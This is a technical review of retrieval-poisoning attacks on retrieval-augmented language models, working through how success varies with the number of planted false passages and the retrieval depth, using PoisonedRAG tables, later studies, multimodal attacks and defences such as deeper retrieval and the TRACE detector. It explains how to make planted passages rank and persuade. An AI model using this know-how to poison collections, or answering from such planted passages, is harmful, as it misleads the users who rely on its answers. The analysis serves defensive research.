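# How retrieval poisoning depends on the number of planted passages and the number of passages retrieved

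## The three quantities and how success is counted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages from a document collection, such as Wikipedia, a crawl of the web or a company's internal files. Much of the method's appeal is that an operator can update the collection without retraining the model, whose own knowledge has gaps and stops at the date of its training data. But someone who can edit a wiki page, put up a website or write to an internal knowledge base can also add false passages, which the model may repeat as fact. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, knowledge corruption or retrieval poisoning.

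How often the attack succeeds depends on how many false passages the attacker adds and how many passages the system retrieves. A common claim is that success levels off after two or three false passages. Checking this requires care because published curves that look alike can plot success against different quantities and calculate it over different sets of questions.

### From the collection to the answer

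Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, whose set-up several later studies copy, describe a RAG system as a collection, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same for every passage in the collection. It then computes a similarity score between the question's vector and each passage's vector, usually the dot product. The k passages with the highest scores go forward, and everything below that cut has no influence on the answer. Finally the model receives the question together with the k passages and writes its reply. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, put the whole procedure in one line, which with C for the collection reads:

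answer = G(q, R_k(q, C))

Here q is the question, R_k is the retriever with its cut at k, and G is the language model.

The attacker in these studies changes only C. For one question, he picks a target answer, which is the wrong answer he wants the model to give, and adds planted passages that support it. For example, Zou and colleagues use "Tim Cook" as the target answer to the question of who runs OpenAI. Every other passage in the collection is a genuine passage, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

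A planted passage has to score high enough to be retrieved, and it also has to lead the model to give the attacker's target answer. When Zou and colleagues planted five bare copies of the question, with no false claim attached, the retriever returned all of them, but the model gave the target answer only 3% of the time. When they planted false statements without fitting them to the retriever, it returned only 48% of the planted passages, and the model gave the target answer 69% of the time. Both results come from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

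### Planted count, retrieval depth and planted passages in context

The planted count, N, is the number of passages the attacker plants for one question. The retrieval depth, k, is the number of passages the system retrieves and shows to the model. The attacker chooses N and the operator chooses k, and neither choice constrains the other, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) note when setting up their experiments in *Divide and Doubt*.

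The third quantity, m, is the number of planted passages among the k retrieved and given to the model. In a real attack, m depends on N, k and how the planted passages score against the genuine ones, and nobody sets it directly. It is at most the smaller of N and k, and the other k − m retrieved passages are genuine.

(Strictly, experimenters often put the planted passages for all their test questions into one collection, so a passage meant for one question could take a place in another's context. This seems to be rare. Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 questions that they had not attacked, and planted passages affected the retrieval for under 1% of them.)

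Studies usually report m through two ratios from search engineering, precision and recall. Precision is m/k, the fraction of the retrieved passages that are planted (the planted share). Recall is m/N, the fraction of the planted passages that the retriever returned.

If N = 5 and k = 5, and the retriever returns four of the planted passages, precision and recall are both 4/5 = 0.8. The two are always equal when N = k, which is why papers that set both to five often print a single number. If N stays at 5, k rises to 20, and all five planted passages are retrieved, recall is 5/5 = 1 but precision is only 5/20 = 0.25. The attacker cannot do better at the retrieval stage, yet three quarters of what the model reads is still genuine. Low precision at large k is therefore a poor indicator of how well the planted passages ranked. Similarly, with N = 10 and k = 5, the highest possible recall is 0.5,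 because only five of the ten planted passages can be retrieved.

Published precision and recall figures are averages over questions, and an average can hide a lot. A mean recall of 0.8 at N = 5 could mean that every question had four planted passages in context. It could also mean that four questions in five had all five and the rest had none. In the second case a fifth of the questions were never under attack at all. Exposure, the probability that at least one planted passage is among the k retrieved, separates the two cases: it is 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. (When N = 1, exposure and mean recall are the same number.)

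### Three experiments that look alike

There is more than one way to plot success against the number of planted passages, and much of the confusion about levelling off comes from mistaking one kind of curve for another.

Suppose the experimenter holds k at 5 and raises N. Each planted passage that is retrieved displaces a genuine one, so the curve reflects both more false support and less true support. If planted passages already fill all five places at N = 5, m has reached its maximum and the curve must flatten beyond that point. It would flatten even if the model were still very responsive to additional false passages, because no more can reach it.

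Raising k while holding N fixed can have two opposing effects. It brings more genuine passages into the context, which may weaken the influence of the planted ones (dilution). It can also bring in a planted passage that had ranked too low to be retrieved, which helps the attacker. Which effect is larger depends on where the planted passages rank.

The experimenter can also skip the retriever and set m by hand, building a context of k passages with one, two or three planted among them. This isolates the model's response to the planted passages but does not measure whether an attacker could get that many retrieved.

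"Three planted passages" may mean three in the collection or three passed to the model, and the two counts are equal only when recall is 1. Zou and colleagues ran all three kinds of experiment, so their study is unusually useful for telling them apart.

### Retrieval times persuasion

A short formula connects the experiments. Write r(m; N, k) for the probability that exactly m planted passages are among the k retrieved when the attacker has added N. Write g(m, k) for the probability that the model gives the target answer when its context holds m planted and k − m genuine passages. The overall success rate is then

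S(N, k) = r(0; N, k) × g(0, k) + r(1; N, k) × g(1, k) + … + r(M; N, k) × g(M, k)

where M is the smaller of N and k. The r factors describe retrieval and the g factors describe persuasion.

As an invented example, let N = 2 and k = 5. Suppose the retriever returns neither planted passage for 10% of questions, one for 20% and both for 70%. Suppose the model gives the target answer 5% of the time with no planted passage in context, 50% with one and 75% with two. Success is then 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.63. It would be 0.75 if the retriever always returned both passages, so retrieval failures lower success by 12 percentage points. The 63% alone does not distinguish this system from one that always retrieves both passages but whose model gives the target answer less often, although a third planted passage or a larger k would affect the two systems quite differently.

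Other papers make the same split under other names. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) records whether a planted passage reached the top k separately from what the model then answered. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), which deals with passages that carry hidden instructions to promote a product, divides retrieval further. Many deployed systems run a second ranking step, called a reranker, over the first batch of results, and a passage has to pass both steps before the model sees it. This changes only what goes into r in the formula.

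The formula is exact when g(m, k) is measured on the questions for which the retriever returned m planted passages. An experiment that sets m by hand measures g over all questions, which may give a different value. If the retriever returns only one of five planted passages for a question, that question probably has strong genuine passages competing with the planted ones, and those passages are also the most likely to give the model the right answer. Using published values of g from experiments with hand-set m would then overstate success at low m, by an amount that has to be measured.

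In the term with m = 0, g(0, k) need not be zero. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared each system's answers to the same question with and without planted passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, adding a cautionary instruction to the model's prompt cut the share of answers containing the target answer by 13 percentage points in the clean collection, which had no planted passages. At least 13% of answers must therefore have contained the target answer without any planting, probably because some questions offer two alternatives and a correct reply can easily mention the wrong one too. For this reason, Dahal and Xiong mark a target answer as "newly induced" only if it was absent from the clean reply.

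### Which questions count

The attack success rate is the fraction of attacked questions to which the model gives the target answer, including questions the system already got wrong without the attack. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the unattacked system correctly answered 70% of the Natural Questions items, 80% of those from HotpotQA and 83% of those from MS MARCO, and the rest were still counted.

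The answer-flip rate counts successes the same way but includes only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues report this rate but call it an attack success rate. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Zou and colleagues, even when the dataset, the retriever and k are the same.

How far apart can the two rates be? If the system was right on 70% of questions before the attack, then

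attack success rate = 0.70 × (answer-flip rate) + 0.30 × (success rate on questions already wrong)

Suppose a study reports an attack success rate of 50%. If the attack worked on every question the system was already getting wrong, the answer-flip rate is only 29%. If it worked on none of them, the answer-flip rate is 71%. At a success rate of 97%, the range shrinks to between 96% and 100%. The choice of denominator therefore matters a great deal near the bottom of a curve, where the curve for one planted passage usually starts, and hardly at all near the top. Since the claim about levelling off concerns how much is gained after the first few passages, an error in the starting point directly changes the estimate of that gain.

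Questions the system already gets wrong are presumably easier to attack, because the model has less true information to counter the false. If so, the attack success rate would be higher than the answer-flip rate. To confirm this guess, a study would have to report results separately for questions the system originally got right and those it got wrong.

The baseline for an answer-flip rate should be the same system retrieving from the same collection before the planted passages are added. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) instead starts from the questions a model answered correctly with no retrieval, which were 74 of 100 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama 3.1. Clean passages changed 38% of those correct answers for GPT-4o and 42% for Llama 3.1, while poisoned passages changed 57% and 56%. A good part of the apparent damage therefore occurred without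 any attacker.

### Reading a point on the curve

Most studies decide whether the model gave the target answer by searching for it as a string in the reply. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) does this and separately reports accuracy, the share of replies containing the correct answer. Success and accuracy need not add up to 100%, because a reply can contain both answers or neither, and the model may decline to answer, which Pereira and colleagues count separately. So a drop in success at greater depth does not necessarily mean that the system has recovered the right answer. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a reply that contains both answers as a failure for the attacker.

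String matching seems fairly reliable when planted passages fill the context. With N = 5 and k = 5, Zou and colleagues read the replies themselves and got rates within eight points of the automatic ones for all five models they checked. String matching looks much less reliable with one planted passage among five. Dahal and Xiong found the target answer in 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies from Llama 3 8B, but a second language model, used as a judge, classified only 35 of the replies as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and judges. But a model given conflicting passages may mention both answers, and a bare string search counts such a reply as a successful attack, which also inflates the low end of the curve.

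Finally, the results are subject to sampling noise, since Zou and colleagues, Zhurekbay and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Dahal and Xiong all attack 100 questions per dataset. The 95% margin of error is roughly ten points either way at a true success rate of 50%, and about six at 90%. Reusing the same questions at every planted count makes differences between neighbouring counts somewhat more reliable than those margins suggest, but a gain of two or three points from one more planted passage is still too small to distinguish from no gain.

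## One to five planted passages among five retrieved

PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, released in February 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025) was the first paper to give detailed curves for small numbers of planted passages. It measured attack success at every count from one to five, on three question sets and for two kinds of attacker, while later studies often report only two or three counts. Newer language models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its figures are best read as a historical baseline.

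### The PoisonedRAG experiment

The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, each of which has its own collection of passages. The HotpotQA collection, also from Wikipedia, holds 5.2 million passages, about twice as many as the Natural Questions collection. The MS MARCO collection holds 8.8 million passages from web pages found through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Zou and colleagues drew ten questions at random from each set, attacked them together, and repeated this ten times with new questions, for a total of 100 per set. They used only questions with short factual answers so that they could score the replies with a string search. GPT-4 supplied a target answer for each question, and the authors checked by hand that it was wrong.

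The attack targeted a simple system in which Contriever, an openly available neural retriever, fetched the five highest-scoring passages. Google's PaLM 2 then answered from those passages, with its randomness set close to zero.

GPT-4 wrote the planted passages, each about 30 words of ordinary prose that stated the target answer as fact. Zou and colleagues first tested each one as the only passage in a language model's context, and replaced it if the model did not give the target answer, up to a limit of 50 tries. Nearly every planted passage could therefore make a model give the target answer on its own, so when one fails among four genuine passages, the genuine passages are the likely reason.

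They considered two kinds of attacker. Both could make the planted passages resemble the question, but only an attacker with access to the retriever could also use its similarity scores to adjust the wording. Neither could read the collection or query the system's language model.

With five planted passages and five retrieved, the attacker without access succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS MARCO. The attacker with access did about as well, at 97%, 94% and 90%. Against seven other models, including GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA 2, the attacker without access got the target answer 88% to 98% of the time. The size of the collection also made little difference. When Zou and colleagues put the same questions to a system built on 21 million passages from all of English Wikipedia, the success rates were 95%, 100% and 94%. This makes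 sense, because passages ranked below the top five have no effect, however many there are.

Attacks with five planted passages were somewhat less successful against more elaborate systems. The success rate fell to between 73% and 87% against Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check the relevance or quality of the retrieved passages. Against an agent that ran its own searches over several steps, the rate was 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets.

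### Raising the planted count

Zou and colleagues then held k at 5 and raised N from one to ten. They report that success rose until N reached 5, then levelled off at a high rate. Recall was consistently high up to N = 5, so almost every additional planted passage entered the context.

The curve flattens beyond five planted passages because only five passages are retrieved, although it may not be perfectly flat. On MS MARCO, the attacker without access had a recall of 0.89 at N = 5, so genuine passages still held about one in nine of the retrieved places. A sixth or seventh planted passage could take some of those places.

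On a chart that runs from one to ten planted passages, half of the points lie beyond the limit of five retrieved passages, so the curve appears to climb quickly and then level off. This may be one reason people believe that a few planted passages work as well as many.

### Setting the number in context by hand

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues bypassed the retriever and set m directly. They kept the context at five passages. One to five of these were planted, chosen at random from those they had made for the question, and the rest were genuine. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, which is also the number of successes because each set had 100 questions.

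| Question set | Access to retriever | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 40 | 67 | 83 | 92 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | no | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 51 | 75 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| MS MARCO | no | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |
| MS MARCO | yes | 35 | 56 | 75 | 87 | 93 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the gain from each added passage, in percentage points:

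| Question set | Access to retriever | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 28 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 27 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| HotpotQA | no | 10 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 24 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| MS MARCO | no | 21 | 19 | 9 | 6 |
| MS MARCO | yes | 21 | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | | 22 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

With one planted passage among the five retrieved, the attack succeeded on 45% of questions on average. Each additional planted passage usually raised the success rate by less than the one before, but on HotpotQA the increases stayed nearly constant when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

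By the same averages, the attack failed on 55% of questions with one planted passage in context, 33% with two, 18% with three, 10% with four and 3% with five. Each added passage removed at least two fifths of the remaining failures. The later passages added fewer percentage points to the success rate because fewer failures were left, but for the operator, the fifth passage still removed most of the remaining correct answers or refusals.

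Access to the retriever gave the attacker no advantage in this experiment. With four or fewer planted passages, the attacker with access did better in some rows and worse in others. With five, the attacker with access did worse on every question set, and scored 93% to 97% compared with 99% to 100% without access. This is to be expected, because tuned wording helps a passage rank, and ranking no longer matters here. Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuning also slightly damages the meaning of the text, which would make it less persuasive.

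The table also allows a rough check on the full attack, in which the retriever did the choosing. Take MS MARCO without retriever access. With N = 5 the retriever returned 89% of the planted passages, or 4.45 per question on average, and the attack succeeded on 91% of questions. If every question had either four or five planted passages in context, the table would imply a success rate of

0.55 × 93% + 0.45 × 99% = 96%

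If instead 89% of questions had all five and the remaining 11% had none, the implied rate would be about 88%, plus a little for questions where the model gives the target answer anyway. The observed 91% lies between the two estimates. Its margin of error is about six points, too wide to tell which estimate is closer to the truth, but the two experiments are consistent with each other.

### Testing the claim of a plateau

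The third planted passage adds 8 to 19 points in all six series, so the effect does not plateau at two.

A plateau at three planted passages is harder to rule out. On HotpotQA with retriever access, the success rate was nearly flat, rising from 91% with three to 93% with four and 94% with five. The other five series gained between 14 and 22 points from three to five. Whether gains of that size are real depends on the sampling error.

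A success rate p measured on 100 questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100). Two of the series have a rate of 84% at three planted passages. The standard error there is 3.7 points and the 95% margin is about ±7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 77% to 91%. The single step from 84% to 90% on Natural Questions is therefore well within sampling error. If the two rates came from separate samples of questions, the margin on their difference would be about nine points.

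The rise in successes over the two steps together, from three planted passages to five, is unlikely to be due to chance in five of the series. Zou and colleagues presumably used the same 100 questions at every count, but they do not publish which questions succeeded at which count. On Natural Questions with retriever access, 83 questions succeeded with three planted passages in context and 97 with five. Only three questions failed at five, so at most three can have switched from success to failure, and in that case 17 switched the other way. If the extra passages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than three times in a thousand. This is the reading of the totals least favourable to a real effect, and on the same reading chance is also an unlikely explanation for the other four rising series. For the HotpotQA series with retriever access, the most favourable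 reading is that three questions switched to success and none switched back, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four.

(These calculations treat the questions as independent, which is not quite right. Dahal and Xiong, who reuse the PoisonedRAG passages, note that questions share planted passages in groups of ten, and they compute their intervals by resampling whole groups. If outcomes within a group tend to go together, the true margins are somewhat wider.)

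The jump to 100% at five planted passages may be weak evidence against a plateau. No genuine passage is left in context at that point, so the jump may have more to do with the loss of all contrary evidence than with a fifth false passage. But success also rises by an average of eight points between three planted passages and four, when one genuine passage remains. The margin of error on that gain is about five and a half points, even if one counts only the 300 distinct questions and ignores that two attackers tried each of them.

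One series seems to level off because its planted passages had a lower maximum success rate. They reached only 94% even when they filled all five places and nothing contradicted them, so three passages had already come close to that maximum. Zou and colleagues examined failed attacks and found that some planted passages contained the correct answer, which GPT-4 had included by mistake when writing them. The model then picked out that answer even when every passage in its context was planted. Adding more passages of the same kind would not prevent these failures, so they limit the success rate.

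A looser version of the claim does fit the data. In the five rising series, three planted passages achieved between 78% and 86% of the success that five did, which reasonably suggests that an attacker does not need dozens. A defence that removes two of five planted passages could still be useful, since on these numbers it would have saved 14 to 22 questions in a hundred in five of the six series.

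### Later curves

The six series all come from PaLM 2 and one kind of planted passage, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong planted the PoisonedRAG passages against three openly available models from 2024, which are newer than PaLM 2 but no longer recent. They tested N = 1 and N = 5, again with Contriever retrieving five passages. On HotpotQA, going from N = 1 to N = 5 raised success from 60% to 96% for Llama 3 8B, from 57% to 95% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 80% to 100% for Mistral 7B. On Natural Questions, success rose from 64% to 92% for Llama 3 8B and from 72% to 98% for Mistral 7B.

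The gains from one planted passage to five are 20 to 38 points, compared with 43 to 58 in the series from Zou and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because the newer models gave the target answer more often with one planted passage. The string search accounts for part of this because it overcounts. On HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B produced the target answer in 17% of replies, and Mistral 7B in 19%, even with no planted passage in the collection. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the string search counted 64 replies from Llama 3 8B with the target answer, while the judge model found that 42 endorsed it. Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters made almost no difference on HotpotQA, with either one planted passage or five.

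Dahal and Xiong have only two points per curve, so they cannot show where between one and five planted passages the rise slows down. They also reran the model on the successful N = 5 attacks, keeping only one of the planted passages at a time. At least one of the five was enough to bring back the target answer in all 96 cases on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on Natural Questions. This result could easily be mistaken for evidence of an early plateau, but planting a single passage succeeded only 60% and 64% of the time.

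The two tests differ in what else the model reads. When N = 1, the planted passage shares the context with four genuine ones. When N = 5, planted passages take nearly all the places, and Dahal and Xiong did not replace the ones they removed, so the model read the remaining planted passage with few or no genuine ones beside it. The test also counted a question as a success if any one of up to five planted passages worked alone. The result therefore shows that planted passages do not have to work as a group, but it does not show that the other four were unnecessary, since they had kept genuine passages out of the context.

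The number of planted passages also affected detection. One of the detectors Dahal and Xiong tried looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage and none of the 96 that used five. Adding passages may therefore still affect detection even if the attack's success rate has levelled off.

Some later curves do flatten early, most likely because success is already close to 100%. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that divides the falsehood between two kinds of planted passage. One attaches the target answer to a different but similar subject, and the other claims that the two subjects are equivalent, so the model must combine them to reach the false conclusion. The system retrieved ten passages and answered with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With one passage of each kind, the success rate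 was already above 91% on Natural Questions and above 92% on HotpotQA, and it flattened near 100% as the number of planted passages grew. On MS MARCO, it rose from 84% to 97% as the number of passages carrying the target answer increased from one to five.

Two features of that experiment make its curves look flatter than those of Zou and colleagues. The curves start at two planted passages, because the attack needs one of each kind. The attacker could also test variants on the target system, with up to 25 queries per question, and keep one that worked, which the PoisonedRAG attackers could not do. An attack that starts above 90% has less than ten points left to gain, which is too little to show whether adding passages has stopped affecting the model or the model already gets almost every question wrong.

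A different kind of levelling appears in work on knowledge graphs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, studied systems that retrieve from a network of facts, each linking two things by a relation, instead of from passages. Their attacker could only insert facts, and only by connecting things and relations that already existed in the graph. In one of their examples, a single false link between Manchester and England is enough to make the system answer "United Kingdom" when someone asks in which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. The gains shrank beyond about four planted facts per answer. (Their k is the number of planted facts, so a reader who takes it for the retrieval depth will misread the curve.)

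Four planted facts are not equivalent to four planted passages. A planted fact works by completing a chain from the subject of the question to a wrong answer, and once the chain exists, a further fact can only add another route. The attacker also prepared several wrong answers for each question, whereas a PoisonedRAG attacker has one target answer. Even if each fact is counted as a passage, the levelling comes later than two or three. Retrieval does not seem to have been the obstacle, since at least one planted fact was retrieved for over 90% of the attacked questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to the language models' prior knowledge, which led them to discount the false facts.

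At the other extreme, attack success was low and still rising at five planted passages. In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) attacked a LightRAG system that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. LightRAG retrieves both text passages and entries from a graph that it builds from the same documents. The planted passages gave a false value for a rule. The system answered 150 questions, split into two halves of 75, three times each. Success with one, three and five planted passages was 16.0%, 17.3% and 21.8% in one half and 10.7%, 15.1% and 26.7% in the other.

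The thesis had registered the prediction of a rise before the first attack run, and the trend was clear: when a program shuffled the three counts at random within each question 50,000 times, not one shuffle produced a trend as strong. In both halves the gain from three to five was larger than the gain from one to three, which is the opposite of a plateau. (With 75 questions in each half the margins are around nine or ten points, so the rise is much better established than the acceleration.)

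The success rate is low partly because he counted a reply as a success only if it contained the false value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. The correct value was missing far more often, from 37% of replies with one planted passage and 61% with five, averaged over the two halves.

With N = 1, the system already cited the planted passage in every reply, so better retrieval cannot explain the rise. The planted passages did not crowd out the genuine ones either, because LightRAG did not limit its context to five passages. As N went from one to five, the average number of genuine references in a reply doubled from about 3.5 to 7, while the planted share of all references rose from about 22% to 42%. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, two planted passages among five make up a share of 40%, and all six of their curves were still rising at that point.

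## Five planted passages among up to fifty retrieved

If five planted passages work so well because they fill the context, the operator could try retrieving more than five. Zou and colleagues tested this by keeping N at five and varying k, with the same questions, retriever and language model as before.

### Success against retrieval depth

Zou and colleagues first varied k, the number of passages retrieved, from one to ten. The attack's success rate was high for every k up to five, and fell as k rose further. They got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with other language models.

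At k = 1 the model reads only one planted passage, and at k = 5 it usually reads five. Success was high at both values because the planted share of retrieved passages stayed close to 100% throughout this range. In the contexts that Zou and colleagues set by hand, one planted passage among four genuine ones succeeded on only 35% to 54% of questions. The model reads one planted passage both there and at k = 1, so the four genuine passages probably account for most of the difference. Some of it may come from the choice of passage, since the model gets the highest-ranked planted passage at k = 1, while the hand-set contexts used a random one. An attacker has little reason to plant more than one passage against a system that retrieves only one, provided that the planted passage ranks first.

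Retrieval failure cannot explain the fall beyond k = 5, because a larger k can add passages to the context but never remove any, so m cannot decrease. If anything, m rose slightly. On Natural Questions without retriever access, 4% of the planted passages were outside the top five, and some of these must have been retrieved as k increased, because recall was close to 100% at larger k.

In the formula for overall success, r(5; 5, k) is then close to 1 and every other r is close to 0, so that

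S(5, k) ≈ g(5, k)

With all five planted passages retrieved, raising k only adds genuine ones, so attack success falls because the k − 5 genuine passages dilute the planted passages' effect on the model's response.

Dilution could work in two ways. Some genuine passages contradict the planted ones. In one failed attack that Zou and colleagues describe, the question was who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" and the planted text named John Newton. The retriever also returned a genuine passage crediting William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered with Dix. Other genuine passages are just on the same subject, but they make the context longer and the false claim less prominent, which may weaken the attack. Raising k adds both kinds, so this experiment cannot measure how much each contributes.

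### Retrieving fifty passages as a defence

Zou and colleagues also tested retrieving many more passages as a defence, which they call knowledge expansion. If the attacker has planted N passages and the system retrieves k, where k is greater than N, at least k − N of the retrieved passages must be genuine. With five planted passages and k = 50, that leaves 45 genuine passages and a planted share of about 10%.

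At k = 50, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions without retriever access and 43% with it, compared with 99% and 94% at k = 5. The difference between 41% and 43% is well within sampling error. Zou and colleagues plot curves for all three question sets but give k = 50 figures only for HotpotQA. They use these figures to show that the defence is incomplete, so HotpotQA may well be the set where the attack held up best.

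The paper concludes that knowledge expansion, which means retrieving more passages, "still cannot completely defend" against the attack. This is true but understates the result, because retrieving more passages cut the attack's success by more than half and no other defence tested came close. Rewording the question before retrieval, so that planted passages match it less well, lowered success on HotpotQA only from 99% to 93% in one case and from 94% to 86% in another. Deleting exact duplicates from the collection had no effect, because the planted passages for each question were all worded differently.

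Still, adding 45 genuine passages helps surprisingly little compared with removing the planted ones. In the hand-set HotpotQA contexts, the attack succeeded on 54% and 51% of questions when one planted passage was among four genuine ones. With five planted passages among fifty, success was only about ten points lower, and that gap may partly be noise. So reading ten times as much text protected the operator about as well as replacing four of the five planted passages with genuine ones, or slightly better. If a filter could find those four, it would give similar protection with a much shorter context.

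The model gave the target answer about four times in ten when 10% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the rate of target answers is not simply proportional to the planted share. Five short passages that support the same claim can apparently outweigh a much larger number of genuine ones, perhaps because many of the genuine passages do not address the question.

The attacker can also respond by planting more passages. With k fixed at 50, success rose again as N increased beyond five. With only five passages retrieved, success had stopped rising at N = 5, apparently because the context was full. The result at k = 50 fits that explanation, since retrieving more passages left room for more planted ones. Any statement that success levels off at a certain number of planted passages therefore has to include the number of passages retrieved.

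If the retriever returns every planted passage, an attacker needs 25 of them to restore a planted share of one half at k = 50, and 50 to fill the whole context. Producing that many takes little effort, since Zou and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 GPT-4 queries per passage, depending on the question set. Getting them into the collection may be harder, because 25 false edits on one subject are more likely to attract a moderator's attention than five.

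(All of the k = 50 figures come from PaLM 2, so neither the 41% nor the size of the drop should be carried over to newer models without a fresh measurement.)

### A depth test with pictures

In *Poisoned-MRAG* (March 2025), Liu, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on a system that retrieves images together with text. Each entry in its collection pairs an image with a paragraph, and the user's question comes with an image. For example, a user might send a photograph of the White House and ask which building it shows, while the attacker wants the answer "Buckingham Palace". The test used InfoSeek, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, with a collection of 481,782 pairs. They attacked 50 questions and planted five pairs for each.

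The planted pairs were of two kinds. Dirty-label pairs combined the user's own picture with a false description. Clean-label pairs used a generated picture that matched the false description, with small alterations that made the retriever score it as similar to the user's question. A human moderator would be more likely to notice a dirty-label pair, because its picture and text disagree.

Liu and colleagues report two success measures, one for answers and one for retrieval. The answer measure is the usual attack success rate, except that GPT-4o, rather than a string search, judges the replies. They describe the retrieval measure as the ratio of planted pairs "successfully retrieved in the top-k candidates", which could mean the recall m/N, the exposure or the planted share m/k.

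The retrieval measure is evidently the planted share, the fraction of retrieved pairs that were planted. With N = 5 and k = 3, the measure was 100% for dirty-label pairs, but recall could not have exceeded 3/5, or 60%. In another experiment, the system deleted entries with duplicate pictures, which left one dirty-label pair per question, and the measure dropped to 33%. If it measured exposure, two thirds of the questions would have had no planted pair in context. Yet the model gave the target answer on 54% of the InfoSeek questions and on 78% of those from OVEN, a second set of picture questions. A planted share of 33% fits this result, since it corresponds to one planted pair among three retrieved.

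The retrieval measure falls steadily beyond k = 5 because five planted pairs can make up at most 5/k of the retrieved results, even when all five are still in the context. That limit is 83% at k = 6, 63% at k = 8 and 50% at k = 10.

Up to k = 5, the answer measure was 100% for dirty-label pairs and about 90% for clean-label pairs. At higher k, the dirty-label rate stayed above 80%, while the clean-label rate dropped sharply. So the dirty-label attack is the only one of the two where the answer measure declined less than the retrieval measure.

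Liu and colleagues attribute the clean-label drop to the generated images, which look unlike those in the genuine pairs. Once some genuine pairs enter the context, the model can therefore tell the two groups apart and answer correctly. A dirty-label pair contains the same image that the user sent, which presumably makes its false description look like the best match. The numbers of planted and genuine pairs were the same in both attacks, so dilution must also depend on how the planted pairs compare with the genuine ones.

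The planted pairs faced strong competition from genuine ones in this experiment. Without an attack, the retriever always placed a pair related to the question in the top three. Five planted pairs can push that pair down by at most five places, so the context must include it once k reaches 8.

With ten planted pairs, both measures stayed near 100% at every depth tested. This agrees with the finding of Zou and colleagues that planting more passages counteracts deeper retrieval. It also reveals something about the range of the experiment. A planted share near 100% with N = 10 is possible only if k does not go much above ten, so at N = 5 planted pairs must have made up about half of the context or more. The dirty-label attack therefore never faced anything like the 10% share in the PoisonedRAG test, and its success rate of over 80% does not contradict the 41% found there. (With 50 questions,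 the margin of error on a rate of 80% is about eleven points.)

### What deeper retrieval costs

The most direct drawback of retrieving more passages is that each answer takes more computation, which Zou and colleagues note but do not quantify. In the collection they built from all of English Wikipedia, every passage is 100 words long, so five passages come to 500 words and fifty to 5,000. The operator has to process the extra text for every question, including the vast majority that nobody has attacked, whereas the attacker has to plant each additional passage only once.

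Deeper retrieval can also interfere with other defences. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (June 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues present a detector called TRACE and test it at several retrieval depths in an appendix. The appendix measures only detection, so its discussion of "poisoning dilution" is not evidence that deeper retrieval weakens the attack.

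TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several retrieved passages. It first calculates how strongly each word in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an affirmative answer, and keeps the influential phrases that appear in at least four passages. It then repeats the calculation for each of these phrases, with the phrase as the text to be predicted. If an influential word from the phrase recurs in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm. The method suits PoisonedRAG because all the passages that PoisonedRAG plants for a question are written to produce the same target answer.

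In the depth test, every attacked context contained the five PoisonedRAG passages for the question. The rest were naturally retrieved passages, five at k = 10 and fifteen at k = 20. The results are averages over the three question sets and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 4B and Phi-4-mini).

| k | Planted share | Alarms with planted passages | Alarms without planted passages | Detection time per question |
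|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 13% | 3.8 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 58% | 10.1 seconds |
| 20 | 25% | 99% | 85% | 50.0 seconds |

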